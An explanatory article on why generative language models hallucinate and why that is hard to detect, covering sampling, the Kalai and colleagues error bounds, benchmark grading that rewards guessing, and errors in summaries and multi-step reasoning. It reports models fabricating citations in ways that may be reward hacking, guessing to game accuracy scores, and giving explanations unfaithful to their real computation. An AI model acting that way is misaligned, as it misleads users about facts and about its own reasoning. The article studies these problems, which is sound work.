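# Errors and opacity in generative AI, and why they are hard to detect

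## How generative models produce answers and what counts as a failure

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a very large collection of existing examples. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produce text. They sometimes produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. Generative models also suffer from opacity, which means that the people who use a model, and usually the people who built it, cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Either problem can occur without the other, but opacity makes hallucinations harder to catch, because a reader who cannot see where a statement came from has little basis for deciding whether to check it.

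Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example of a hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" GPT-5 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The chatbots made up all three expansions. A real meaning is PanGenome Graph Builder, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) present in *Building pangenome graphs* as software that represents the variation among many genomes in one graph.

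One hand-picked question shows the form of the failure but not how often it happens. A human assistant who did not recognise the letters would probably have said so or asked where they came from. None of the three systems produced an abstention, which is a response that declines to answer or says that the model does not know.

### From prompt to answer

A language model does not take in text as letters or as whole words. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short strings of characters: a common word, a piece of a rarer one, a comma. The model itself is an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes the tokens of the prompt as input and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the formula again on the longer text.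 An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$\hat{p}(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_i \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

A separate step, called sampling, picks one of the candidates. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Greedy decoding always takes the first. Plain sampling draws at random in those proportions, so the third candidate comes up one time in five. Operators can change these odds with the "temperature" setting T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.2, the three candidates end up at roughly 92%, 7% and 1%. Operators can also use nucleus sampling, or top-p, which excludes the least likely candidates. With p = 0.80, only the first two remain.

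This randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers. It does not fully explain hallucination, because if a false continuation has the highest probability, greedy decoding will choose it every time.

So the important question is where the probabilities come from. Most of the work happens in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. At each position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability on that token. A probability of 50% costs 0.69; a probability of 1% costs 4.6. The program then nudges the parameters to make the penalty smaller. Repeated over an enormous corpus, this yields a very good autocomplete system, with good grammar and a great deal of factual content. Kalai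 and colleagues point out what such a system does with the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" if that birthday never occurred in the training data. Dates are what follow those words, so it may well produce a date. (They also argue, on statistical grounds, that some errors of this kind would arise even from a corpus without a single falsehood in it.)

Post-training then shapes the autocomplete system into an assistant, using examples of good answers, human or automated ratings, and rewards. It can make the model less likely to give false answers and more likely to abstain, and developers have used it to reduce hallucination substantially. But it adjusts the same parameters, so the finished model still assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the system still picks one.

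No step in that loop checks a statement against the world. The model only cuts text into tokens, computes probabilities, draws a token and appends it. Its contact with the facts came before the user typed the question, through the corpus and through the ratings and rewards of post-training. True answers are common because true continuations are often the probable ones. Many chatbots can now also search the web and place the pages they find in the prompt. This gives the model much better material to work from, but it still generates the answer token by token, and the answer can depart from the pages. As far as the Methods section of the PGGB paper shows, none of the three chatbots searched the web.

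### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, without signalling doubt. A misspelling, or a full paragraph where the user asked for one sentence, is an ordinary error because it makes no false claim. "I'm not sure, but maybe 1809" is not a hallucination even if the year is wrong, because it expresses uncertainty. GPT-5's PGGB answer began by noting that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but this general remark about abbreviations cast no doubt on the expansion that followed.

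Hallucination is harder to distinguish from fiction. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) separate the two by purpose, since creative output is deliberate, whereas neither the designer nor the user intends a hallucination. They acknowledge that some cases are unclear. The same invented quotation can be acceptable in a historical novel but a hallucination in a biography.

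Researchers do not agree on which errors count as hallucinations, so two published "hallucination rates" may measure quite different things. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. About 35% used the word only for confident or plausible errors, 40% for any factual error, 21% for output unfaithful to a document, and 4% for output that contradicts itself. They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three thought that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, and four reported having done so in their own work.

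The older way to classify hallucinations comes from tasks such as summarising, where the model works from a source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that nobody can verify from it. In Alansari and Luqman's example, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the reference text names Jane Austen. The answer "Charles Dickens" would be an intrinsic hallucination. "Jane Austen, who completed the manuscript in 1797" would be extrinsic, because the reference text does not include that date.

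An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source doesn't support, but it may still be true. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in the document is faithful to its source but false. Later surveys therefore separate faithfulness, which is agreement with the prompt and its documents, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. A lawyer who wants a contract summarised cares mostly about faithfulness. Someone who asks a chatbot about PGGB has supplied no document and can only care about factuality.

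Kim and colleagues divide wrong answers differently, by what happens when the question changes its wording but keeps its meaning.

- **Semantic illusion.** Suppose that a model answers "Charles Dickens" to "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" but "Jane Austen" to "Name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*." The right answer was within reach and the first wording failed to bring it out. The term comes from an experiment on people, who readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah.
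- **Confabulation.** Suppose that the question concerns the birthday of a private person who never appeared in the training data, and every wording brings a confident wrong date. The dates may differ from one wording to the next. None is right, which suggests that the model cannot reach the needed knowledge at all.
- **Expressed uncertainty.** No wording brings the right birthday, but at least one brings "I don't know" or an openly doubtful guess. Kim and colleagues do not count this as hallucination.

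This test cannot classify the PGGB answers because the published example includes only one wording of the question and one answer per chatbot. A second wording might have produced an answer about the genome software.

The labels also depend on how thoroughly the tester searches for a correct answer. Kim and colleagues used up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. A single correct answer makes an error a semantic illusion, so further attempts can only shrink the confabulation count. They therefore treat that count as an upper limit on what a model cannot reach. But they set no minimum for how often the correct answer had to appear, so a lucky guess would count as knowledge. This is a real concern because correct answers were rare. For the typical semantic illusion, only about 17% of the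 paraphrases produced the correct answer on Gemma and 13% on Llama.

Instructions mattered even more. When the prompts asked only for a short answer, confabulations made up 36% of the wrongly answered questions and expressed uncertainty made up 2%. Kim and colleagues then added one instruction inviting the model to write "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, so much of the most stubborn confident error disappeared. This does not show that the models would abstain in ordinary use, because a single doubtful response under a single instruction was enough to reclassify a question from confabulation to expressed uncertainty. The distinction will matter for automatic error detectors. The same team re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations.

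### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" once described something useful in computer vision, where "face hallucination" meant adding plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. Researchers in machine translation later applied the word to output unrelated to the source sentence, and newspapers adopted it after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Many computer scientists dislike the term, partly because hallucinating means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model does not perceive anything. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that the word makes plain errors sound like quirks.

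People who want a medical term tend to prefer "confabulation", which clinicians use for false accounts that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. It fits better than "hallucination" because it concerns statements, not perceptions, but it still compares the model to a human mind. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) draw this parallel in *Hallucinations in LLMs* but say they mean it only as an explanatory analogy. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist through every rewording, while Kalai and colleagues write of "confabulated acronyms" without testing for this. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". That term avoids the medical analogy, though in everyday English a fabrication is usually deliberate.

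The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in a 2024 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* that everything a language model outputs is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On their view, whether an answer is true or false is an accident.

Of the four words, this one describes the generation loop most accurately. It overstates how accidental correct answers are, because post-training rewards them and makes them more frequent. It also covers right and wrong answers alike, so it can't be used to measure how many are wrong. "Hallucination" persists mainly because it is already in common use.

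### Outputs that nobody can explain

Opacity, in the first sense, means that people cannot explain why a model gave a particular output, even when they can see its inputs, outputs and numerical parameters. DeepSeek's developer could in principle replay the PGGB answer and record every multiplication that led to "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The record would contain billions of numbers, and nobody could tell from it alone which learned associations made "Guard" more probable than "Genome".

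A user can also ask the model to explain its answer. It will usually give a reason, but it generates that reason token by token, just as it generated the answer, and nothing guarantees that the reason matches the earlier computation. An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation may read just as well, but it is in effect a hallucination about the model's own workings. This second problem is arguably worse for the user, who at least knows that an explanation is missing when an answer is untraceable.

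Whether an answer is wrong is a separate question from whether anyone can explain it. Suppose a model is asked how many times the letter e occurs in "bookkeeper" and answers two, when the correct answer is three. Kalai and colleagues trace mistakes of this sort to tokens. The model may receive "book" and "keeper" as two numbered units with no letters visible inside them, which makes the letters hard to count. This explains why the model is bad at the task, but not why it answered two instead of four. If the model instead answers three, it may have learned how each token is spelled and added up the e's, or this puzzle and its answer may have been in its training data. The user sees the same digit either way and cannot tell from it whether the model would get the next word right.

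## Why training produces confident falsehoods

Nobody can trace how DeepSeek arrived at "Perfect Guard Group Buy", but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) gives a good general account of why models trained this way make up answers. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even when the corpus contains none. They also argue that models still make up answers after post-training because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. This second claim is partly a theorem and partly a conjecture about how developers behave, and it needs more scrutiny.

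In their running example, from May 2025, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### From generating statements to judging them

The proof compares generating valid statements with deciding whether a given statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. Deciding validity is an ordinary classification task, like sorting photographs into cats and dogs, and statisticians have studied for decades why classifiers fail. The proof shows that any model that generates well can also be used to judge validity well, so where good judging is impossible, good generating must be impossible too.

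Take all the plausible statements a model might produce, and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For the judging test, draw half the statements from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise label it an error. Then:

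$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates a statement.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the makeshift classifier labels wrongly. Tossing a coin would give one half.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, since there are many more ways to be wrong. One person's birthday has 364 wrong dates, against one right date and "I don't know".
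- δ is the difference between two shares: how much of the model's output lies above the threshold of 1/|E|, and how much of the training text does.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the classifier's mistakes on each side of the threshold. Suppose the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/|E|, so the classifier accepts it. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it more than twice as often. Now suppose valid statements below the threshold make up 30% of the training text. They make up 15% of the test, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. If δ is zero, the model also generates below-threshold statements 30% of the time. Few of those can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest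 of the 30% must be errors.

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining makes it small as a side effect of minimising its penalty. If 70% of the training text lies above the threshold but only 60% of the model's output does, training has not yet reached a minimum, because raising the probability of every above-threshold statement by a common factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the average penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the steepness of the penalty as that factor changes, and at a minimum the steepness is zero. This assumes the model can make roughly that adjustment, which seems a safe assumption for large networks. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero without distinguishing true statements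 from false ones.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, which is consistent with the inequality. If abstentions make up 10% of the training text and 100% of the model's output, δ is 0.9 and the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. So a model can avoid these errors, but only if its output stops resembling its training text, and pretraining rewards the model for matching that text.

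The proof applies to any program fitted to a large body of text, whether or not it generates text one token at a time. The assumption of error-free text also makes the result stronger, because real corpora contain falsehoods that models repeat, and one would expect those to raise the error rate.

### Facts that appear only once

True statements are hard to tell from false ones when no pattern separates them. Spelling follows patterns, so pretrained models rarely misspell words. For birthdays, which follow no such pattern, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, makes a comparison with sorting pet photos by the pets' dates of birth, a task that skill at recognising cats would not make any easier.

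For facts of this kind Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. They assume that each question, such as "When is this person's birthday?", has one correct answer, which chance picks independently of every other answer. The training data consist of N samples, each of which pairs a question with its correct answer or with an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. Whatever the training method, the following then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

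$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

The singleton rate, the share of samples seen exactly once, matters because it estimates the probability that the next sample will be entirely new. Kalai and colleagues credit this estimator to Alan Turing. For example, someone who reads many obituaries and keeps meeting names that turn up only once should conclude that many more names remain unread. The unavoidable errors therefore concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. A model could in principle memorise every birthday that appeared once, but the trained model is independent of any birthday that never appeared. The proof in the Kalai and colleagues supplement uses this independence directly, treating the date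 as if chance picked it after training ended.

Suppose that N is 100 million and the singleton rate is 20%. The term for wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. Six times the natural logarithm of 100 million is about 110.5, so the sampling term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46 points. Subtracting both terms from 20% leaves an error rate of at least 18.0% minus δ. The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*. The 35 is 6 ln 300 rounded up, and the 300 comes from requiring 99% certainty.

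With fewer samples, the bound weakens quickly. At one million samples, the sampling term grows to 11.8 points and the floor drops to about 7.7%. Below roughly 330,000 samples, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound gives no information, since an error rate cannot be negative. For a bound on birthday errors alone, N counts only statements about birthdays, so it can be far smaller than the corpus.

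Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this floor. They describe a simple program that memorises every answer it has seen. For any other question, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the same example, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, with a δ of zero. The program makes up dates because it imitates the training text, which usually gives a date in that position.

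Real facts are less random than this, since a surname is some evidence of nationality and a job title is some evidence of age. Kalai and colleagues report that an empirical follow-up by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. But the bound is only a minimum rate, and one well-known kind of hallucination is far more common than that. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs and cite them in later work, so references to books and articles should have a low singleton rate, yet models are notorious for inventing them.

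Kalai and colleagues attribute wrong titles to poor models, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their general inequality applies here too, since a model that represents something badly also classifies it badly. Their example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", so it cannot distinguish the case that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind" and must be wrong at least half the time. Counting letters is a milder case. Asked in ten trials for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which first writes out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought), spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Better models make fewer errors of this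 sort, but not fewer errors about unrecorded birthdays.

### Why a guess scores better than an abstention

Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that survive post-training to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess at a stranger's birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however small the chance of being right.

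"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks from mid-2025 leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention could score below an answer with factual errors, because it might count as unhelpful, worth three or four points, while a "fair" answer containing hallucinations earns five or six.

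Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Wei and colleagues (2024), who designed SimpleQA, did not intend it to be used this way. Their paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and describes the ideal model as one that does not attempt questions when it lacks confidence.

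The obvious remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error costs L. A model with probability p of being right should answer when its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If t is the fraction on the right, the penalty is L = t/(1 − t), so an examiner who wants answers only when confidence is above t should deduct that amount for each error.

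| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for an error | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | Answer if more likely right than wrong |
| 0.75 | 3 | Answer if more than 75% likely to be right |
| 0.9 | 9 | Answer if more than 90% likely to be right |

(The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but this is a misprint. The correct figure is 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the *Nature* version.) Giving partial credit t for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive as the penalty.

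The American SAT once penalized wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams have too. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. If the rule stays hidden, the test partly measures whether the model happens to guess as readily as the examiner would like. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since a wrong acronym does little harm but a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues also want existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside dozens of accuracy scores.

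When GPT-5-mini was told that errors carried no penalty and asked for its best guess, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Much of its earlier shortfall in accuracy had therefore come from declining to guess.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the choice of rubric would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a simple consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, then checks whether its two answers agree. The system returns the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. They ran all 4,326 questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

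On ordinary questions, which mention no scoring rule, the check reduced both errors and correct answers in every model. The error rates below are the published accuracy minus the published score at a penalty of 1, so rounding may shift them by a point.

| Model | Errors without check | Errors with check | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
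| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per hundred questions, along with 7 right ones. Most people would accept that tradeoff, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When each error subtracts a point, the check raises GPT-5's score on the same answers from 0.05 to 0.28, and it improves the other three models' scores as well.

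Under open rubrics, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty. At a stated penalty of 1, for example, Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.46 to 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.17. At a penalty of zero, the gains were only one or two points. The prompt forbade abstention there, so when its two answers disagreed, the model chose the better one instead of abstaining. Those gains came from choosing between guesses, so they don't show that open rubrics reconciled accuracy with caution.

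At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check had negative scores, even though the prompt stated the rule. A system that abstained on every question would have scored zero. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

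Labelling errors in the test may account for some of the shortfall at a penalty of 9. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for a library of AI tests, lists noisy and incorrect labels among SimpleQA's faults. At a penalty of 9, a correct answer that is marked wrong because of a faulty label scores −9 instead of 1, a loss of ten points. At a penalty of 3 the loss is four points, so labelling errors matter less.

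A larger gap in the experiment is that Kalai and colleagues trained no model on open rubrics. They showed that a different scoring rule would favour a cautious system, which is almost a matter of arithmetic, but they did not show that adopting the rule would make models hallucinate less in ordinary use. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts. A model could learn to respond to a stated penalty for errors and still guess when the prompt doesn't include one.

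### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method could eliminate hallucination. They represent the truth as a computable function that assigns a correct output to every input, and a language model as another computable function. Hallucination is any inconsistency between the two. No model can learn all computable functions, so a model used as a general problem solver will be wrong on some inputs.

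The usual proof of such a result is a diagonal argument. Given a list of all the models in some class, we can define a truth function that differs from model 1's answer on question 1, from model 2's answer on question 2, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that a model cannot eliminate hallucination by internal means such as a chain of thought, and that retrieval and human oversight are indispensable. That advice is sensible, but it would be equally sensible if hallucinations were common yet avoidable in principle.

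The preprint gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate. OpenAI writes in its summary that hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain.

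The two sides define "hallucination" differently. Xu and colleagues count any answer that differs from the truth function's as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The diagonal argument fails under the more usual definition, a false statement presented as fact, because a model can decline to answer question 1 and assert nothing false. The argument still supports the claim that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept. But it doesn't establish how often errors must occur, since the proof needs only one wrong answer per model. The title of another theoretical paper addresses both inevitability and frequency: *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

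Kalai and colleagues are right that confident falsehoods are not inevitable, but their example is a database system, which differs from a chatbot in an important way. The database system abstains at the right moments because it can look up whether an entry exists. A language model has no such index, so it has to estimate whether it is likely to be right, and that estimate can be wrong. OpenAI replies that recognising one's limits can be easier than having the knowledge. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply abstain, whereas a model that has learned some has to work out how confident to be. That is plausible, but partial knowledge is the hard case in this example, and a large general model has only partial knowledge of most subjects.

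The system in the counterexample is also nearly useless. Kalai and colleagues cite two theoretical papers, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), on the general trade-off between validity and breadth. A model has validity if it produces no invalid output, and breadth if it can produce the full range of valid output. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range.

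For example, suppose the training examples are 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the hidden rule is either "powers of two" or "multiples of four". A model that produces 12 is wrong if the rule is "powers of two". A model that produces only numbers that fit both rules, such as 64, makes no mistakes, but it never produces 12, 20 or 24, even if the rule is "multiples of four". More examples may settle this case, but if the set of possible rules is rich enough, the same ambiguity always remains.

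Declining to answer is one way a model can give up breadth. A developer can nearly always reduce the number of false statements by having the model answer fewer questions, but has to decide how many answers to give up.

### How much the grading explains

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy-based leaderboards lead to models that answer too often instead of abstaining. Their mathematics shows only that guessing is the best policy for maximising accuracy. Whether real models guess for this reason depends on how strongly leaderboard scores shape training, which the researchers do not measure in either version of the paper. In the *Nature* version, they say that developers in effect optimise these scores when choosing data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but leaderboards evidently did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5-mini, which abstained on more than half of SimpleQA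 and scored below its predecessor on accuracy.

Leaderboards are not the only thing that discourages abstention. Much of post-training relies on a reward model, a program that scores candidate answers and so determines which behaviour training reinforces. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that reward models, like benchmarks, penalise abstention, and that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers even when these contain errors. Users may well contribute too, since they want answers, and a company whose chatbot often declines has reason to worry that they will go elsewhere. If so, developers would have a commercial motive to train confident models even after every leaderboard had changed its scoring. Neither version of the paper tests how much users mind an abstention.

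Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate two possible causes of fake citations, training incentives and ignorance, by experiment. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An answer with citations looks well supported, and a grader who does not check them cannot tell real ones from fake ones. Naboulsi asked twelve freely downloadable models, taken from successive stages of training, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions concerned well-known works, others concerned real but obscure works, and the rest had no correct citation at all. A model that fabricates only out of ignorance should behave much the same on the last two groups, since it cannot give a correct citation in either case.

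In Naboulsi's study, post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. This is an exception to the general finding that post-training reduces hallucination, though a model that gives few citations also has few chances to invent one. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original pretrained ones. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer did not account for the whole increase. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features alone, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It ranked the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

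Incentives may explain this result, but Naboulsi's preregistered test did not support that explanation. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but the data showed no such pattern, either with twelve models or after three more were added. Instruction-following could also explain the fabrication, since post-trained models do what users ask and the users asked for citations. Some of the fabrication rates are also upper limits, because the language model that checked the citations sometimes failed to find works that exist. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes with it. Neither Naboulsi nor Kalai and colleagues have run that experiment.

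## Errors in summaries, reasoning and reports of completed work

A model that never saw Adam Kalai's birthday can only guess or abstain. Many other errors occur even though the model has all the information it needs. The document to summarise may be in the prompt, the earlier steps of a calculation may already be written out, or a log may record every action the system took. Readers can catch some of these errors with a quick check, but others leave nothing in the text to check.

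### Summaries that add, distort or omit

Suppose a surveyor reports that a house's roof is sound, that its boiler needs replacing within two years, and that the surveyor could not get into the cellar. A summary that calls the roof "sound and fairly new" adds something that isn't in the report. A summary that gives the boiler ten years distorts the report. The summary "The roof is sound, but the boiler needs replacing within two years" is accurate but omits that the surveyor could not get into the cellar.

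A reader who has the report can catch the addition and the distortion by checking each statement against it. The same check does not reveal that the third summary omits the cellar, because both of its statements are true and the report supports them. To find the omission, the reader has to go through the whole report and decide what the summary should have mentioned, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

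An automatic checker also misses omissions if it splits a summary into claims and compares each claim with the source. The third summary scores two out of two. To measure coverage, somebody has to list the points that belong in the summary. Every summary leaves things out, and which omissions matter depends on the reader. The cellar matters a great deal to a buyer but not to a plumber quoting for the boiler. An omission is not a hallucination, since it states nothing false, so a low hallucination rate is no evidence that a system omits little.

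### Reasoning from a wrong step

A hall has 17 rows of 24 seats. The organisers keep 8 seats, and four schools share the rest equally. Suppose a model calculating each school's share writes 17 × 24 = 388 instead of 408, but does everything else correctly. It subtracts 8 to get 380, divides by four and answers 95. The right answer is 100.

The mistake carries forward because a language model takes its own earlier output as input. Once 388 is in the text, the model has no separate record that this number is less reliable than the 17 and the 24, and it is likely to continue with text that agrees with it. If the chain of thought is visible, a reader can redo the multiplication and find the error, provided the written steps are the ones that produced the answer, which isn't always true. A reader who sees only "95 seats each" sees a plausible number and can't tell which step to doubt.

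Over many steps, even rare mistakes add up. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of completing every step correctly falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is still about 90% after 100 steps, so small differences in reliability per step matter a lot for long tasks.

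Assuming that errors are independent is a simplification, and it can make performance look worse or better than it is. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and never produce an error, while the other half are hard and produce one on 2% of steps. The average step is still 99% reliable, but about 57% of 100-step tasks finish without an error, rather than 37%. Errors can also cause further errors. If the chance of a first error stays at 1% per step, 37% of runs still finish without one, but the runs that go wrong contain more errors than the formula predicts.

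The formula also treats every error as permanent. If a model caught and repaired four out of five of its errors, the effective error rate would be 0.2% per step, and about 82% of 100-step tasks would end without an uncorrected error. Whether a model can repair that many depends on how noticeable the errors are. A program that crashes produces an error message that the model can read, but a wrong date in a biography produces no such signal. A model that re-checks its work may also replace a correct step with a wrong one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its current flagship, reasoning models learn during training to recognise their mistakes. This describes the aim of the training, not a measured rate of successful repair.

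### Snowballing in larger models

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) coined the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model makes a false statement early and then defends it, even though it could recognise the statement as false if shown it separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint from July (Chakrabarti, 2026), argues that larger models do this more than smaller ones.

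Chakrabarti asked 11 open models from three families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, for long factual answers such as biographies, and used Claude with web search to check each claim. From these labels, Chakrabarti estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of a response and how much that share rose, in relative terms, by the end. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 family on open-domain questions. The "end" column is the starting share increased by the relative rise. It is approximate because the two published figures come from different statistical fits.

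| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end (approx.) | Supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 37.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 51.7% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 59.3% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 68.7% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 75.2% |

The title is misleading if "reliability" means how often the model is right, because the largest model is more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest is at the start. The relative rise also grows with model size partly because larger models start from a smaller share. In percentage points, the rise is about 9 for the smallest model and between 15 and 23 for the others, with no upward trend among models of 1.7 billion parameters or more.

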